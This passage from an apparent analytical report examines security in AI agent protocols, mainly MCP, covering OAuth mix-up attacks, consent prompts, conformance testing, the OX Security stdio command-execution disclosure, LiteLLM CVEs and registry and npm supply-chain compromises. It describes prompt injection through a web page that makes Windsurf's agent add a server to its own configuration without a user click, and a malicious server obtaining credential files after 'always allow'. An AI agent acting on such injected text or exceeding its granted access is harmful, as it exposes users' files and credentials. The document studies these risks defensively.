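In another scenario, they shut down three of eight agents every two minutes. A2A kept 98.85% of its earlier rate of finding answers, ACP 92.41%, ANP 86.96% and Agora 81.29%. ANP and Agora, the two protocols with the strongest connection security, coped worst with the crashes. Du and colleagues attribute A2A's result to its simple connections, which let an agent resume as soon as it restarts, without repairing a long-lived session.

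No published test found so far measures how often attacks succeed under rival agent protocols when the model, host, tools and hostile text are kept the same. Such a test would also have to report how many legitimate tasks the agents completed, because a protocol can look safe simply by preventing agents from doing much.

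## Consent, authorization and logging: what was added to MCP and how much of it is used

AttestMCP, the extension that Maloyan and Namiot tested, would protect agents only if most server developers adopted it. The same is true of the safeguards that MCP's maintainers have added to the standard. Supporters of a dominant protocol expect a safeguard in its rules to reach nearly every agent, and MCP's history is one test of that expectation.

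### Five versions in 21 months

A remote server that holds private data must identify the user behind each request. With OAuth, the user logs in on a page run by an authorization server, which then gives the client an access token, a string of characters that works like a temporary key. The client attaches this token to each request to the MCP server. Anyone who steals the token can usually use it too, so many of MCP's rules govern who can obtain a token and where it works.

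MCP has had five versions, and each one after the first changed the authorization rules.

| Version | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization framework |
| March 2025 | First framework, built on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Separate authorization servers; each token tied to one MCP server |
| November 2025 | Permissions requested step by step; a new way for applications to identify themselves |
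| July 2026 | Clients check which authorization server sent a reply; open registration of applications deprecated |

MCP's first authorization framework, described as comprehensive in the March 2025 changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025), lasted 12 weeks in its original form. It made MCP servers responsible for logins and for issuing tokens. Parecki (2025), who contributed to the change, explained that the June version moved both jobs to separate authorization servers. Developers who had built a login system into a server that spring had to remove it or fall behind the standard.

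The June version also dealt with malicious servers that collect tokens. If a token works everywhere, a server that receives it can use it on another server to act in the user's name. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced a rule that the client must state which server it wants a token for. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also requires servers to reject tokens meant for anyone else, although the protection depends on the authorization server supporting it too.

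In November, Model Context Protocol (2025) added a way for agents to ask users for permissions gradually. For example, an agent can start with permission to read files and request permission to change them only when a task requires it.

### How a client can give away the key

An agent's host often connects to many MCP servers, which may use different authorization servers. According to Model Context Protocol, this makes the mix-up attack, an old OAuth problem, more common.

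Suppose someone adds a recipe server run by an attacker to an application that also connects to their email. The application sends the person's browser to the recipe server's authorization server to log in. The attacker's software forwards the browser to the email provider's login page. The page is genuine and names an application the person knows, so they may well approve. The email provider then returns a one-time code, which the application must exchange for a token. But the application is still treating this as a login to the recipe server, so it sends the code to the attacker, who can use it to get into the email account.

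Since July 2026, clients have had to record which authorization server they are using before they open the browser. If the reply includes the sender's name in the "iss" (issuer) field, the client MUST compare it with the recorded server and stop if they differ. In the example, the client would have recorded the attacker's authorization server, the field would contain the email provider's name, and the client would discard the code.

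In *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, Lauber (2026) also considered giving each authorization server its own return address. That wouldn't work with the method MCP now recommends for identifying applications, because the application publishes one fixed file that can't list every authorization server in advance.

The check can fail because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends but does not require that authorization servers include their name in replies. A client rejects a reply with no name only if the authorization server it recorded has announced that it always sends one. In a mix-up attack, the recorded server is the attacker's, which will not announce this. The defence therefore works only if the honest provider sends its name.

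McCaffrey (2026), a core maintainer of MCP, claims in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* that the check closes off this entire class of attack. That is too strong for the July 2026 text, because the name is not yet mandatory for authorization servers. The maintainers expect to make it mandatory in a later version.

Updating an SDK may not be enough either. Lauber explains that the host's own code has to extract the name from the browser's reply and pass it to the SDK. If a host's developers install the new SDK but don't change that code, the SDK has no name to compare and will not stop a mix-up attack. One new sentence in the specification therefore requires work from SDK maintainers, host developers and the companies that run authorization servers.

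### One decision for a whole company

Companies that adopted MCP complained about too many consent screens. Normally, each employee authorizes each server separately, so a company with 1,000 employees and 20 servers needs up to 20,000 approvals. The security team has no control over these choices, and an employee can connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

Enterprise-managed authorization, an optional extension that became stable in June 2026, moves the decision about server access from the employee to an administrator. According to Model Context Protocol, the administrator sets which groups may use which servers in the company's identity provider, the system employees already log in through. When an employee logs in, the identity provider gives the client a signed statement of who they are. The client exchanges this for a token from the MCP server's authorization server, and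 the employee never sees a consent screen for that server.

This is the kind of uniform setup that the 2007 Air Force workshop favoured as a way to prevent configuration mistakes. It also leaves a single record of who had access to what. But one administrator's mistake can now give a whole department access to a bad server, and no employee will see a screen that might have made them suspicious. The extension also settles only who may connect, not whether an agent needs approval before it deletes a file.

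At launch, Okta was the only supported identity provider. Anthropic and Visual Studio Code had added support on the host side, and seven companies, including Atlassian, Canva and Figma, had added it to their servers. Those seven are a tiny part of Anthropic's directory, though they probably account for a much larger share of business use.

The extension still supports the case for convergence. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* points out that any connector can support it, including connectors a company writes for itself. With four incompatible protocols, Okta and every server developer would have had to build the same feature up to four times.

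### Who enforces the answer to "Delete 3 files?"

To show how the 2026 version handles consent to a single action, MCP's maintainers use the example of a server that asks "Delete 3 files?" before it does anything. Suppose a user has told an agent to tidy a folder. The exchange goes like this:

1. The model chooses the delete tool, and the client sends the call to the server.
2. The server replies that it needs input. The reply contains the question, a yes/no field and a piece of encoded text called requestState, which the client must not interpret or change.
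3. The host shows the question to the user.
4. The client sends the original call again, along with the user's answer and the same requestState.
5. If the answer is yes, the server deletes the files.

In earlier versions, the original call stayed open while the server waited for an answer (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*). Now the second call contains everything the server needs, so if a company runs several copies of a server, any of them can finish the job. The 2026 version also allows servers to ask a question only while they are processing a client's request, so a user should never get a prompt unconnected to a request.

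The host is responsible for putting the question to a person. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the host to show which server sent the question and to offer clear ways to decline or cancel. But it only recommends "user approval controls" in general (a SHOULD), as Model Context Protocol (2025) did when it introduced these questions. The server receives only "accept", "decline" or "cancel", plus whatever the user entered, so it cannot detect whether a person clicked a button or the host's software accepted automatically.

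The server is responsible for obeying the answer, and even an honest developer can get this wrong. With a yes/no form, a user can refuse by pressing "Decline" or by selecting "no" and submitting the form. In the second case the client reports "accept", because the user submitted the form. A server that checks only for "accept" would delete the files.

The requestState also needs protection from tampering. In the maintainers' example, it decodes to a step number and three file names, with no signature. If a server trusted this text, anyone who controlled the client could substitute other files after the user had approved the deletion. Akamai, which sells security services, warns that the 2026 version leaves developers to build such protections themselves, but credits it with ending unsolicited prompts and the hijacking of MCP sessions.

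A malicious server can skip asking the user, or ask permission to delete three files and then delete 300. Questions from the server therefore mainly protect users of honest servers from a model's mistakes. Against a malicious server, users depend on the host's own prompt before the call, which MCP recommends but does not require. Since March 2025, servers have been able to label tools as read-only or destructive, and a host could use the labels to decide when to ask. But the server's developer writes these labels, so a malicious server can mislabel its tools.

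*MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how OX Security, which sells security products, tested the host's side of this with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A malicious server asked for a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a file of the kind that often holds passwords and received it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that "always allow" is documented to work this way, and that the model's ability to spot malicious content isn't a security boundary.

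The test used an old model, Haiku 3.5. A newer one might have refused the second request, but the user still wouldn't have seen an approval prompt. MCP doesn't define how far a single approval extends, so each host would have to change to make this safer.

Some hosts support only one of MCP's two kinds of question from servers, and some support neither. The two kinds are forms inside the host and links to a web page. Servers must use links for passwords and payment details, so that neither the host nor the model sees them. The web hosting company Vercel advises developers that client support matters more in practice than the sensitivity of the data. A server must not send a kind of question that the client hasn't declared support for. If a server can't ask before deleting files, its developer has to decide whether it should refuse to delete them or delete them without asking.

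### A common label for separate logs

The July 2026 version gave programs a common way to link their log entries, and it deprecated MCP's own feature for sending them.

When an agent deletes a file, the host, the client, the server and the storage service behind it may each keep a record. An investigator has to match these records, perhaps by comparing times. Model Context Protocol (2026) now documents the names of three fields that programs can attach to a message to link the records. The most important, traceparent, holds one identifier for the whole operation and another for the step that led to the current one. Each program copies the operation's identifier into its own records and passes it on, so a monitoring tool can later assemble the records into a tree that starts with the user's request.

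Several SDKs already did this. With a common rule, everybody now uses the same names, so the trail doesn't break when a request passes from one company's software to another's. But the fields are an optional convention. They also hold only identifiers, so a server that records nothing leaves a gap in the tree, and a malicious server can leave one on purpose. Companies have to pool their records before anyone can see the whole tree.

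The deprecated logging feature let a server send messages such as warnings and errors to the client. The main reasons Model Context Protocol gives for retiring it are that mature tools already did the job better and that every SDK had to include the extra code. Local servers can instead write to their computer's standard error output, and others can use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data.

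Little is lost for security, because the server decided what to report. A company that wants to know what its agents did needs a record that the server can't edit. MCP recommends that clients log tool use but leaves the storage and contents of those logs to outside products, so two companies can both follow MCP and keep very different records of the same incident.

A less prominent change may help more. Requests to remote servers must now include the operation and tool names in their headers, and servers reject requests whose headers don't match their contents. A company that routes its agents' traffic through a gateway can therefore log or block every use of a delete tool without reading the message contents. This works for all the company's remote servers at once, which is the kind of central control that supporters of a single protocol hope for. Calls to a server on an employee's laptop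 don't pass through the gateway.

### What a conformance test can check

In 2026 the maintainers adopted a rule that should narrow the gap Yang and colleagues measured between MCP's specification and its official SDKs. Under MCP's documented process, a proposal that changes the protocol's observable behaviour cannot become final until the conformance suite contains a matching test. The proposal also needs a file that lists every MUST and SHOULD and links each one to a test or a reason for leaving it out.

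Model Context Protocol publicly ranks SDKs in tiers based on the tests. The top tier requires a 100% pass rate, the second requires 80%, and the third has no minimum. This seems to motivate maintainers. The Ruby SDK was among the least complete in Yang and colleagues' count of missing clauses, but Model Context Protocol later announced that it had reached the top tier and passed every test for both versions that count towards the score. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one measures tests passed and the other measures missing clauses, and they cover partly different versions of MCP. Still, this is the clearest sign that an official SDK with many omissions can catch up.

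The rule doesn't apply to proposals that became final before it took effect. Failing a test for a SHOULD requirement produces only a warning. According to Model Context Protocol, a proposal can also become final before the official SDKs implement it.

More importantly, the tests cover only behaviour that another program can observe. They can show that a client rejects a reply from the wrong authorization server, but not that a person saw the question about deleting three files. The testing rule also exempts requirements about what a client displays. An SDK's top-tier status is therefore much better evidence about authorization than about consent, and it is no evidence that the hosts and servers built with the SDK are safe.

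### Surveys of deployed servers

In 2025 the security company Astrix reported that only 8.5% of about 5,200 MCP servers used OAuth. The other 91.5% were not necessarily insecure. Under the MCP specification, servers that run on the user's own computer and communicate directly with the client should take their credentials from the computer's settings rather than use MCP's OAuth framework. Remote servers that provide only public information, such as weather reports, may not need a login either.

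The meaning of 8.5% depends heavily on how many servers fall into these groups. If 85% of the sample ran locally and none of those servers used OAuth, more than half of the remote servers did. If only 20% ran locally, again without OAuth, about a tenth of the remote servers used it. Safety depends on what share of the servers with private data or powerful tools give strangers access, and the overall rate of OAuth use doesn't measure that.

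Two other findings come closer. Muncaster cites a June 2025 analysis of 7,000 servers by the security company Backslash, which found hundreds that anyone on the same local network could reach. About 70 had severe flaws, including excessive permissions. Forkast reports at second hand that Trend Micro, which also sells security products, found 492 servers exposed to the network without authentication or encryption, giving access to 1,402 tools. Some of these servers may have had nothing worth protecting. Without the total number of exposed servers, the 492 can't be turned into a rate.

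A larger and more recent study, OX Security's *15,465 MCP Servers, 0 Governance* (September 2026), covered 15,465 servers in three catalogues: the official MCP registry, GitHub's registry and the marketplace of the programming tool Cline. The findings that Muncaster relays concern the 5,095 internet addresses that the servers used and, despite the report's title, include no figure for OAuth.

Nearly 16% of those addresses led to computers outside the United States. A server's location matters to a company that must keep its data in one country, and MCP has no field for it, though being in another country doesn't make a server unsafe. More worryingly, over 2% of the addresses, at least 100, no longer led anywhere. Some were for sale, so an attacker could buy one and pose as the server that used to be there.

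All of these companies sell protection against the problems they report. This gives them a reason to choose alarming totals, although it doesn't make their counts wrong. None of the surveys measured how many servers follow the July 2026 rules.

Using OAuth doesn't guarantee safety either. On 1 December 2026, Salt Labs, part of the security company Salt Security, described flaws in the MCP logins of a social platform, a payments company and a cloud collaboration service. It didn't name them but said they serve hundreds of millions of people. All three would have counted as OAuth users in a survey, despite these flaws.

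The attacks began with Dynamic Client Registration, which lets an application register itself automatically with a service that has never seen it before. MCP needed something like this because any host is supposed to work with any server without an agreement between the two companies, but an attacker can register an application too. EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers* reports that Salt Labs found a different second weakness at each of the three services. One could send the login code to an attacker's address, another accepted a consent form submitted by the attacker's website, and the third treated the user's earlier approval of an official AI application as approval of the attacker's. A logged-in user who clicked one malicious link could have given the attacker access to business files or payment functions.

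Salt Labs reported no real attacks, and three selected cases can't show how common the flaws are. Obsidian Security had reported similar problems in January, including one in a server from the payments company Square. Yaniv Balmas, Salt Security's head of research, said MCP had not created a new OAuth flaw but had "changed who gets to take part in the OAuth flow." This is a drawback of convergence, because the openness that saves developers from writing 1,000 connectors also lets strangers start a login at services that used to deal only with partners they had approved.

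MCP's security guidance covers all three weaknesses in the second set, calling for exact matching of return addresses, separate consent for each application that registers itself, and protection against forms submitted from other websites. The services had adopted the common protocol without implementing all the checks its maintainers advise.

In July 2026 the maintainers deprecated Dynamic Client Registration. The replacement identifies an application by the web address where it publishes its details. An attacker can publish details too, but only at an address they control, so a service can more easily limit access to domains it trusts. A service that switched would still need to fix its checks on return addresses and consent.

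### How long old versions last

Maintainers of a dominant protocol can also withdraw a dangerous feature for everyone, but MCP's maintainers do this slowly. Sampling, which lets servers use the host's model, has been part of MCP since the first version. Attacks through sampling succeeded most often in Maloyan and Namiot's experiment. The maintainers deprecated sampling in July 2026, partly because it gave attackers a way to inject prompts and steal data. They also found that few clients supported it, in part because the human approval it called for was hard to build.

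Deprecated features keep working, and *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) requires them to stay in the specification for at least 12 months after deprecation. The maintainers can shorten this to 90 days if there is a published security advisory or a known attack and no other remedy, but they haven't done so for sampling. *Deprecated Features* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists the first version released on or after 28 July 2027 as the earliest that can remove sampling or Dynamic Client Registration.

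Before this policy, the maintainers removed features on no consistent schedule. They added a way to send several requests in one batch in March 2025 and removed it 12 weeks later without warning. Also in March 2025, they replaced an old method of connecting to remote servers, but that method was still in the specification 16 months later. Delimarsky reports that large companies called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt".

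An SDK can keep a feature even after the specification removes it, because the SDK may still support earlier versions. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* says that sampling and logging in the Python SDK still work with programs that use the November 2025 version or an older one. Developers can also set a client to behave exactly as it did before 2026. The SDK shows a warning the first time a program uses a deprecated feature, and its maintainers chose a type of warning that Python shows by default. The Ruby SDK includes code that lets new servers answer old clients, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*.

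This compatibility keeps agents running but also preserves old weaknesses. The new rules reach the official SDKs fairly quickly. The maintainers allowed ten weeks between the final draft and the July release, and expected top-tier SDKs to support the new version within that time. Hosts take longer. On the day of the release, Anthropic was still preparing support in Claude, the product MCP was first built for. None of the surveys sorted servers by version, so it is unknown how quickly they follow.

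A change to the MCP specification has the most effect when an SDK can implement it automatically and a test can check the result. The rule that clients must state which server a token is for nearly meets both conditions. Changes have less effect when hosts must redesign a screen or thousands of server operators must change their login systems. Changes would spread faster if the largest hosts blocked servers that use old versions of the protocol, but their users would lose access to every server that is no longer maintained.

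## A disputed design choice copied through the official MCP software

MCP's maintainers can also keep a feature that outsiders call dangerous. In April 2026 OX Security reported that a design choice in the official SDKs let attackers run programs on other people's computers. Anthropic replied that the SDKs were working as intended.

### How a setting becomes a program

Local MCP servers exchange text with the host through stdio (standard input and output), the basic channels between programs on one machine. The client must start a local server before using it, so the host's configuration contains a command, such as one that runs a particular Python file. The SDK passes this command to the operating system.

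The SDK doesn't check that the command will start an MCP server before running it. If the command starts some other program, the SDK fails to connect and reports an error, but by then the program has run. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes the same behaviour in the SDKs for Python, TypeScript, Java and Go.

This is harmless when the computer's owner writes the command, because the owner could run the program anyway. It becomes dangerous when a product lets someone else write the command. Suppose a company's web service has a page for adding MCP servers and passes whatever a visitor enters to the SDK. The visitor can then run programs on the company's machine and read the passwords stored there.

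This design choice belongs more to the SDKs than to the protocol, although OX calls it an architectural flaw in the protocol. MCP's messages don't contain the command, so an SDK could restrict it and still work with existing servers. The small independent library described in llmist's *MCP Security* does this with a list of permitted commands. As with a protocol flaw, though, a developer can't avoid the problem by switching from the official Python SDK to the Java one, because OX found it in every official SDK.

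### Seventeen products and four ways in

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes 17 affected products, three of them unnamed. In 11 of the 17, an attacker could enter a command through the product's own MCP settings. Some of these required no login, and one, Bisheng, required a login but let anyone register.

DocsGPT and Letta didn't offer local servers on their settings pages, but the software behind the pages still accepted them. Flowise and Upsonic allowed only certain programs as a precaution, but OX bypassed both restrictions.

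The programming tool Windsurf had an agent that could edit its MCP configuration file. A malicious web page could use prompt injection to make the agent add a server to the file, and Windsurf would then start that server without any click from the user. Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot had a similar weakness but asked the user for at least one approval. Their makers did not consider this weakness a vulnerability, although the user might approve the edit without knowing what it contained.

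### What the large numbers count

The headline figures in OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* measure quite different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 150 million | Downloads of software in the affected supply chain, including repeat downloads |
| More than 7,000 | Servers reachable from the public internet |
| Up to 200,000 | OX's upper estimate of vulnerable installations |
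| More than 30 | Disclosures that OX made to companies and projects |
| At least 10 | CVE numbers, the catalogue numbers for publicly known vulnerabilities |
| 6 | Live services on which OX ran a command |

The 150 million downloads don't measure how many systems are exposed, because a developer who writes the command into the program and lets nobody else change it adds to that total without being open to this attack. The 200,000 figure is an upper limit, but *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, on bdtechtalks, reported it as "more than 200,000 public servers". The six live services are the most reliable figure because OX tested the attack on them.

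Even a server that anyone can reach may not be vulnerable. OX found 915 publicly accessible installations of LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, and reported that a stranger could take one over without logging in. In a separate scan, the security company Intruder found that 25 of more than 300 LangFlow installations on the internet, at most about 8%, lacked a login. At that rate, roughly 75 of OX's 915 would have been open to anyone. The two scans may have covered different installations, so this estimate is rough.

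The CVE total is also a poor measure. OX's summary table has ten entries, but it gives Bisheng and another product, Jaaz, the same CVE number. The fuller advisory corrects this and lists 12 distinct numbers. LangFlow and Letta have none, although OX demonstrated attacks on both. LiteLLM has two, for closely related weaknesses that a single release fixed.

### From a disclosure to real attacks

LiteLLM is a gateway that companies use to send requests to many AI models, so it often holds the access keys for all of them. OX's finding in LiteLLM was catalogued as CVE-2026-30623. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, stress in *Security Update* that an attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key to exploit it.

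LiteLLM's fix allows only seven commonly used programs to launch local servers, though operators can add others. LiteLLM checks the command when someone adds a server and again when the server starts, to catch bad commands saved before the update. The company also limited the server-testing feature to administrators. That restriction probably protects more than the list does, because the list includes general-purpose programs such as Python, which will run almost any code.

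The vulnerability in the testing feature is tracked separately as CVE-2026-42271. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), anyone with a valid key, even a user with few privileges, could run commands through the feature. The security company Horizon3.ai then combined this vulnerability with a flaw in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM depends on, and could run commands without a key.

On 8 June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that CISA gave federal agencies two weeks to address it. The Hacker News (2026) noted that nobody knew who the targets were or whether any attack had succeeded. According to GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, decoy servers were still recording attempts to exploit the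 flaw in November.

LiteLLM's developers had released a fix before the confirmed attacks, but companies that hadn't installed it were still at risk. Other projects were slower to respond. OX reported the LangFlow problem on 11 January and received a direct acknowledgement on 18 March, 66 days later. Of the ten products in OX's summary table, three had a patch, one had added a warning, and OX listed the other six only as "reported".

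Security teams that rely on public catalogues also had to wait for an entry on LiteLLM's first flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) gives the publication date as 15 July, three months after OX's disclosure.

### Who should check the command

OX argues that the SDKs should prevent the mistake. One proposal is that the developer prepares a list of complete commands and the user can only choose from it. Another is that the SDK blocks arbitrary commands unless the developer turns on a setting whose name makes the danger clear. OX's main argument is that tens of thousands of developers, many with little security training, can't all be expected to discover the problem, but one change to the official SDKs would reach everyone who builds on them.

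OX says Anthropic called the existing behaviour a secure default and said developers were responsible for checking input. Anthropic did not accept the report as a valid vulnerability because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change", according to the part of its reply quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*.

That answer fits a programming tool that asks its user before it edits the configuration, but not Windsurf, which made the change without asking, or a web service like LangFlow, where the person who enters the command may be the attacker. The argument about developers' responsibility covers those cases better, because developers can tell whether a command came from them or from a stranger on the internet, while a library that starts programs has no way to check.

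This also limits what OX's proposals could achieve. If the SDK blocked unfamiliar commands by default, it would block legitimate ones too, and many developers might turn on the dangerous setting and forget it. A list of permitted programs is weak for the reason OX demonstrated on Flowise and Upsonic. A list of complete commands is much stronger, but it suits products whose developers know in advance which servers people will want. The dangerous setting would still be useful, because reviewers and automated tools could search a product's code for it.

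In *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, Hirschberg (2026) defends Anthropic on different grounds. Hirschberg, the chief technology officer of ARMO, another security company, accepts that the flaws in individual products are real but points out that many programmers' tools also run commands named in configuration files. Jupyter, which data scientists use to run code, has done so since about 2015 with a file that looks very similar.

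Hirschberg thinks the tools should be judged by how well they check that the user trusts the command. He ranks direnv, which loads settings for a programming project, highest because it requires approval again whenever the contents of its file change. MCP on Claude Desktop and Cursor ranks in the middle because the user has to approve each server and restart the application. Two features, one for development containers and one for Docker plugins, rank lowest because they require no approval.

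His ranking covers programs on a person's own computer, so it doesn't apply to a company's web service that accepts commands from visitors. A long-standing practice can also still be unsafe. Hirschberg describes North Korean hackers who used a similar feature of the editor Visual Studio Code to break into programmers' machines during fake job interviews. He also concedes that agents make the old practice riskier. Designers assumed that a person would look at a configuration file before a tool used it, but an agent can now write the file after reading a hostile web page.

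### What has changed since April

Anthropic responded to the disclosure by updating its security policy to recommend caution with MCP adapters, particularly those that use stdio. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports OX's complaint that this left the flaw in place and moved responsibility to developers.

The project's current documents take the same position. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable". It requires a client that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the entire command, warn that it could be dangerous and obtain explicit approval (a MUST). It only recommends running the server in a sandbox (a SHOULD), which would limit the damage a malicious program could do. The approval rule would help a person installing a server on a laptop, but on a web service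 the person asked to approve the command could be the attacker.

According to the summary in Model Context Protocol, the project's security policy warns developers that the SDKs' stdio connection "is not a sandbox". The policy holds that the SDK cannot defend against a malicious local server, since the user has already run it. None of these documents limits which commands an SDK will start.

Under the policy, when someone reports a vulnerability in one SDK, its maintainers have to assess whether the others share it, so that they can release fixes together. There is also now a Security Interest Group, open to anyone, whose scope includes isolating local servers and setting common security defaults for the SDKs, according to Model Context Protocol. A proposal like OX's could start there, although the group can only pass it on to the maintainers of the specification or the SDKs.

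### A shared mistake without a shared attack

The case supports part of the argument against a monoculture. The same mistake appeared in 17 products built by different teams. Other researchers had already reported five more examples, including flaws in LibreChat and in MCP's own Inspector tool, but had treated them as separate bugs. Once OX recognized the pattern, it knew what to look for in the next product, and an attacker who recognized it would know too.

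Anthropic's refusal also had wider consequences than a single product maker's would have. LangChain and FastMCP, two popular toolkits for building agents, passed commands to Anthropic's code unchanged, and their maintainers also rejected OX's report. A developer using either toolkit therefore depended on two groups of maintainers who both regarded the check as the developer's job. With several protocols in use, a refusal would have affected only one protocol's users, and customers could have pointed to a stricter competitor.

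Despite the refusal, developers could still fix their own products, as LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT did. But the refusal ruled out the single central fix that supporters of a dominant protocol count on, because the maintainers must first agree that something needs fixing.

OX's results look less like a monoculture from the attacker's side. The researchers had to study how each service handled MCP servers before they could run a command on it. An attack on one product would have needed changes to work on the next, whereas a worm like Slammer could spread between victims without any. Products that kept control of the command weren't vulnerable, whichever SDK they used.

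Developers might have made the same mistake without MCP. Jupyter's developers chose a similar design years earlier, and Knight and Leveson's students showed how easily people working separately can make errors in the same place. A thousand hand-written connectors would also have had no common function name to search for, so similar flaws might have gone unnoticed for longer. But a connector written only for a calendar service doesn't need a setting that can start any program. MCP needs one because people can connect servers its developers have never heard of, and a rival protocol with the same aim would probably need one too.

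OX's list of vulnerable products can't settle this, because OX didn't compare them with products built another way. A better study would take a random sample of agent products that let users add tools. Some would use the official MCP SDKs, some MCP with their own code for starting servers, and the rest another plug-in system or hand-written connectors. The same reviewers would spend equal time on each product and record whether an outsider could run a program on it.

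If products using the official SDKs were vulnerable more often than other MCP products, the shared code would be at fault. If both groups were vulnerable more often than products without MCP, the protocol's design would be the more likely cause. Similar rates in all three groups would suggest that MCP had mainly made a common mistake easier to find. The reviewers should also test whether an attack on one product works unchanged on others, and measure how long each flaw takes to fix, because an attack could spread much further in one group than in another with the same number of flaws.

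Researchers could run an easier test with the official SDKs. If the maintainers of one SDK required OX's warning setting and the others did not, researchers could compare the products developers built with each in the following year. They would have to account for differences between programming languages and their users, but they would learn whether a safer default changes what developers do.

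## Compromised registries and packages

Even if a host keeps strangers from choosing which commands it runs, it can still start a malicious program because the user may have installed a malicious server. Most people don't read a server's code before installing it. They rely on the catalogue that listed the server, the repository that stored it and the developer who wrote it. An attacker who controls any of these can reach agents without finding a flaw in MCP or its SDKs.

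### From the publisher to the agent

Suppose a developer writes a weather server in JavaScript and uploads the code to npm, the main public repository for JavaScript packages (the equivalent for Python is PyPI). The developer then sends the official MCP Registry a short file that identifies version 1.2.0 of the server as the npm package weather-mcp and specifies how to start it. Other catalogues copy the entry. A user finds the server in one of them and adds it to a host. The host runs a command that downloads the package from npm and starts it. Depending on the command, the host may fetch a newer version the next time it starts the server.

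A remote server needs no package. Its registry entry contains a web address, and the operator can change the code behind that address at any time without publishing a new version.

Model Context Protocol (2025) launched the official registry as a preview in September 2025 and described it as a "single source of truth" on which others could build their own catalogues. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that the registry stores descriptions of servers and no code. Its main check is that publishers control the names they use. A developer who logs in through GitHub as "alice" can publish only under io.github.alice, and a company must prove that it controls example.com before it can publish under com.example. According to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*, most kinds of package must also contain the server's registry name, which stops a stranger from claiming somebody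 else's package.

According to Model Context Protocol, the registry doesn't check that a publisher controls a remote server's web address. An impostor could list a company's genuine server under another name, wait until people trusted the entry, and then publish a new version with a different address.

The registry also does not scan code, leaving that to the package repositories and other catalogues. Its maintainers remove malware and spam, but they do not remove servers just for having security vulnerabilities, and the Model Context Protocol project advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

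Hosts are supposed to use catalogues that copy the official registry, rather than the registry itself. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* says these catalogues are expected to copy it about once an hour and add ratings, security scans or their own selection. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* suggests that a company could run its own catalogue to control which servers its AI tools can use. Catalogues differ greatly in how selective they are. In a comparison by the security company UpGuard, GitHub's had about 57 servers, all official, while Smithery's had more than 3,500, 92% of them unverified.

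A2A has no central catalogue for an attacker to poison, but a client must already know which company's website to fetch an Agent Card from. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) proposes search services to fill this gap. Companies would describe their agents and MCP servers on their own websites, and agents would search those descriptions much as people search the web. The search services would again put an intermediary between agents, although several could compete.

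### What an attacker gains at each point

| Point of attack | What the attacker gains | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher's account | New versions under a trusted name | People who install or update that publisher's packages |
| A package repository | Control over the packages it stores | Users of those packages, whatever protocol they use |
| The official registry | Entries that lead to the attacker's package or address | Users of catalogues that copy those entries |
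| A company that hosts servers | The servers' code and the keys that users send them | Everyone connected to those servers |
| An abandoned web address | Requests from agents that still call it | Users who never removed the server |

As of early December 2026, no break-in at the official registry is publicly known. If one happened, the attacker's entries could reach other catalogues within about an hour, though a catalogue that reviewed new entries could stop them. The entries would not alter servers already installed unless a host updated automatically from the catalogue. The registry was much smaller than Smithery in Stein's data, but its reach depends more on how many catalogues copy it without review than on its size.

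### One credential for 3,243 applications

Smithery lists MCP servers and hosts many of them on rented cloud machines. In June 2025 GitGuardian, a company that specializes in leaked credentials, found that anyone who submitted a server could read private files on the machine that prepared it for hosting. One of those files contained a credential for storing server software. Smithery had given it far more permissions than that job needed, so it also let its holder run commands on 3,243 applications. Most of these were MCP servers, and the rest were part of Smithery's own infrastructure.

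To demonstrate the danger, the researchers recorded traffic to one hosted server and captured a client's key for a search service. An attacker could have collected keys from the other servers the same way, or added prompt injections to their replies. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had done so. Smithery replaced the credential one day after receiving the report and finished the fix the next day.

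The danger arose because Smithery hosted servers and so received their users' keys, which a catalogue that only lists servers doesn't. GitGuardian also found that most of the servers used long-lived keys instead of OAuth, so a stolen key could have kept working long after the repair. Wider use of MCP's authorization rules would have reduced that risk, which is a point in favour of a common standard.

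### A trusted package that turned malicious

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. In 2025 a developer with no connection to it copied its open-source MCP server and published the copy on npm as postmark-mcp. According to the security company Koi, 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Those emails could include password resets, invoices and confidential documents.

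Postmark had never published its MCP server on npm, so users had no genuine package there to compare with the fake. The official registry's naming rule lets only Postmark publish under Postmark's domain, which could have helped an attentive user. But the developer could still have listed the package under a personal GitHub name. Koi says the developer used a real name and had a long record of legitimate projects, so an identity check would probably have found nothing suspicious.

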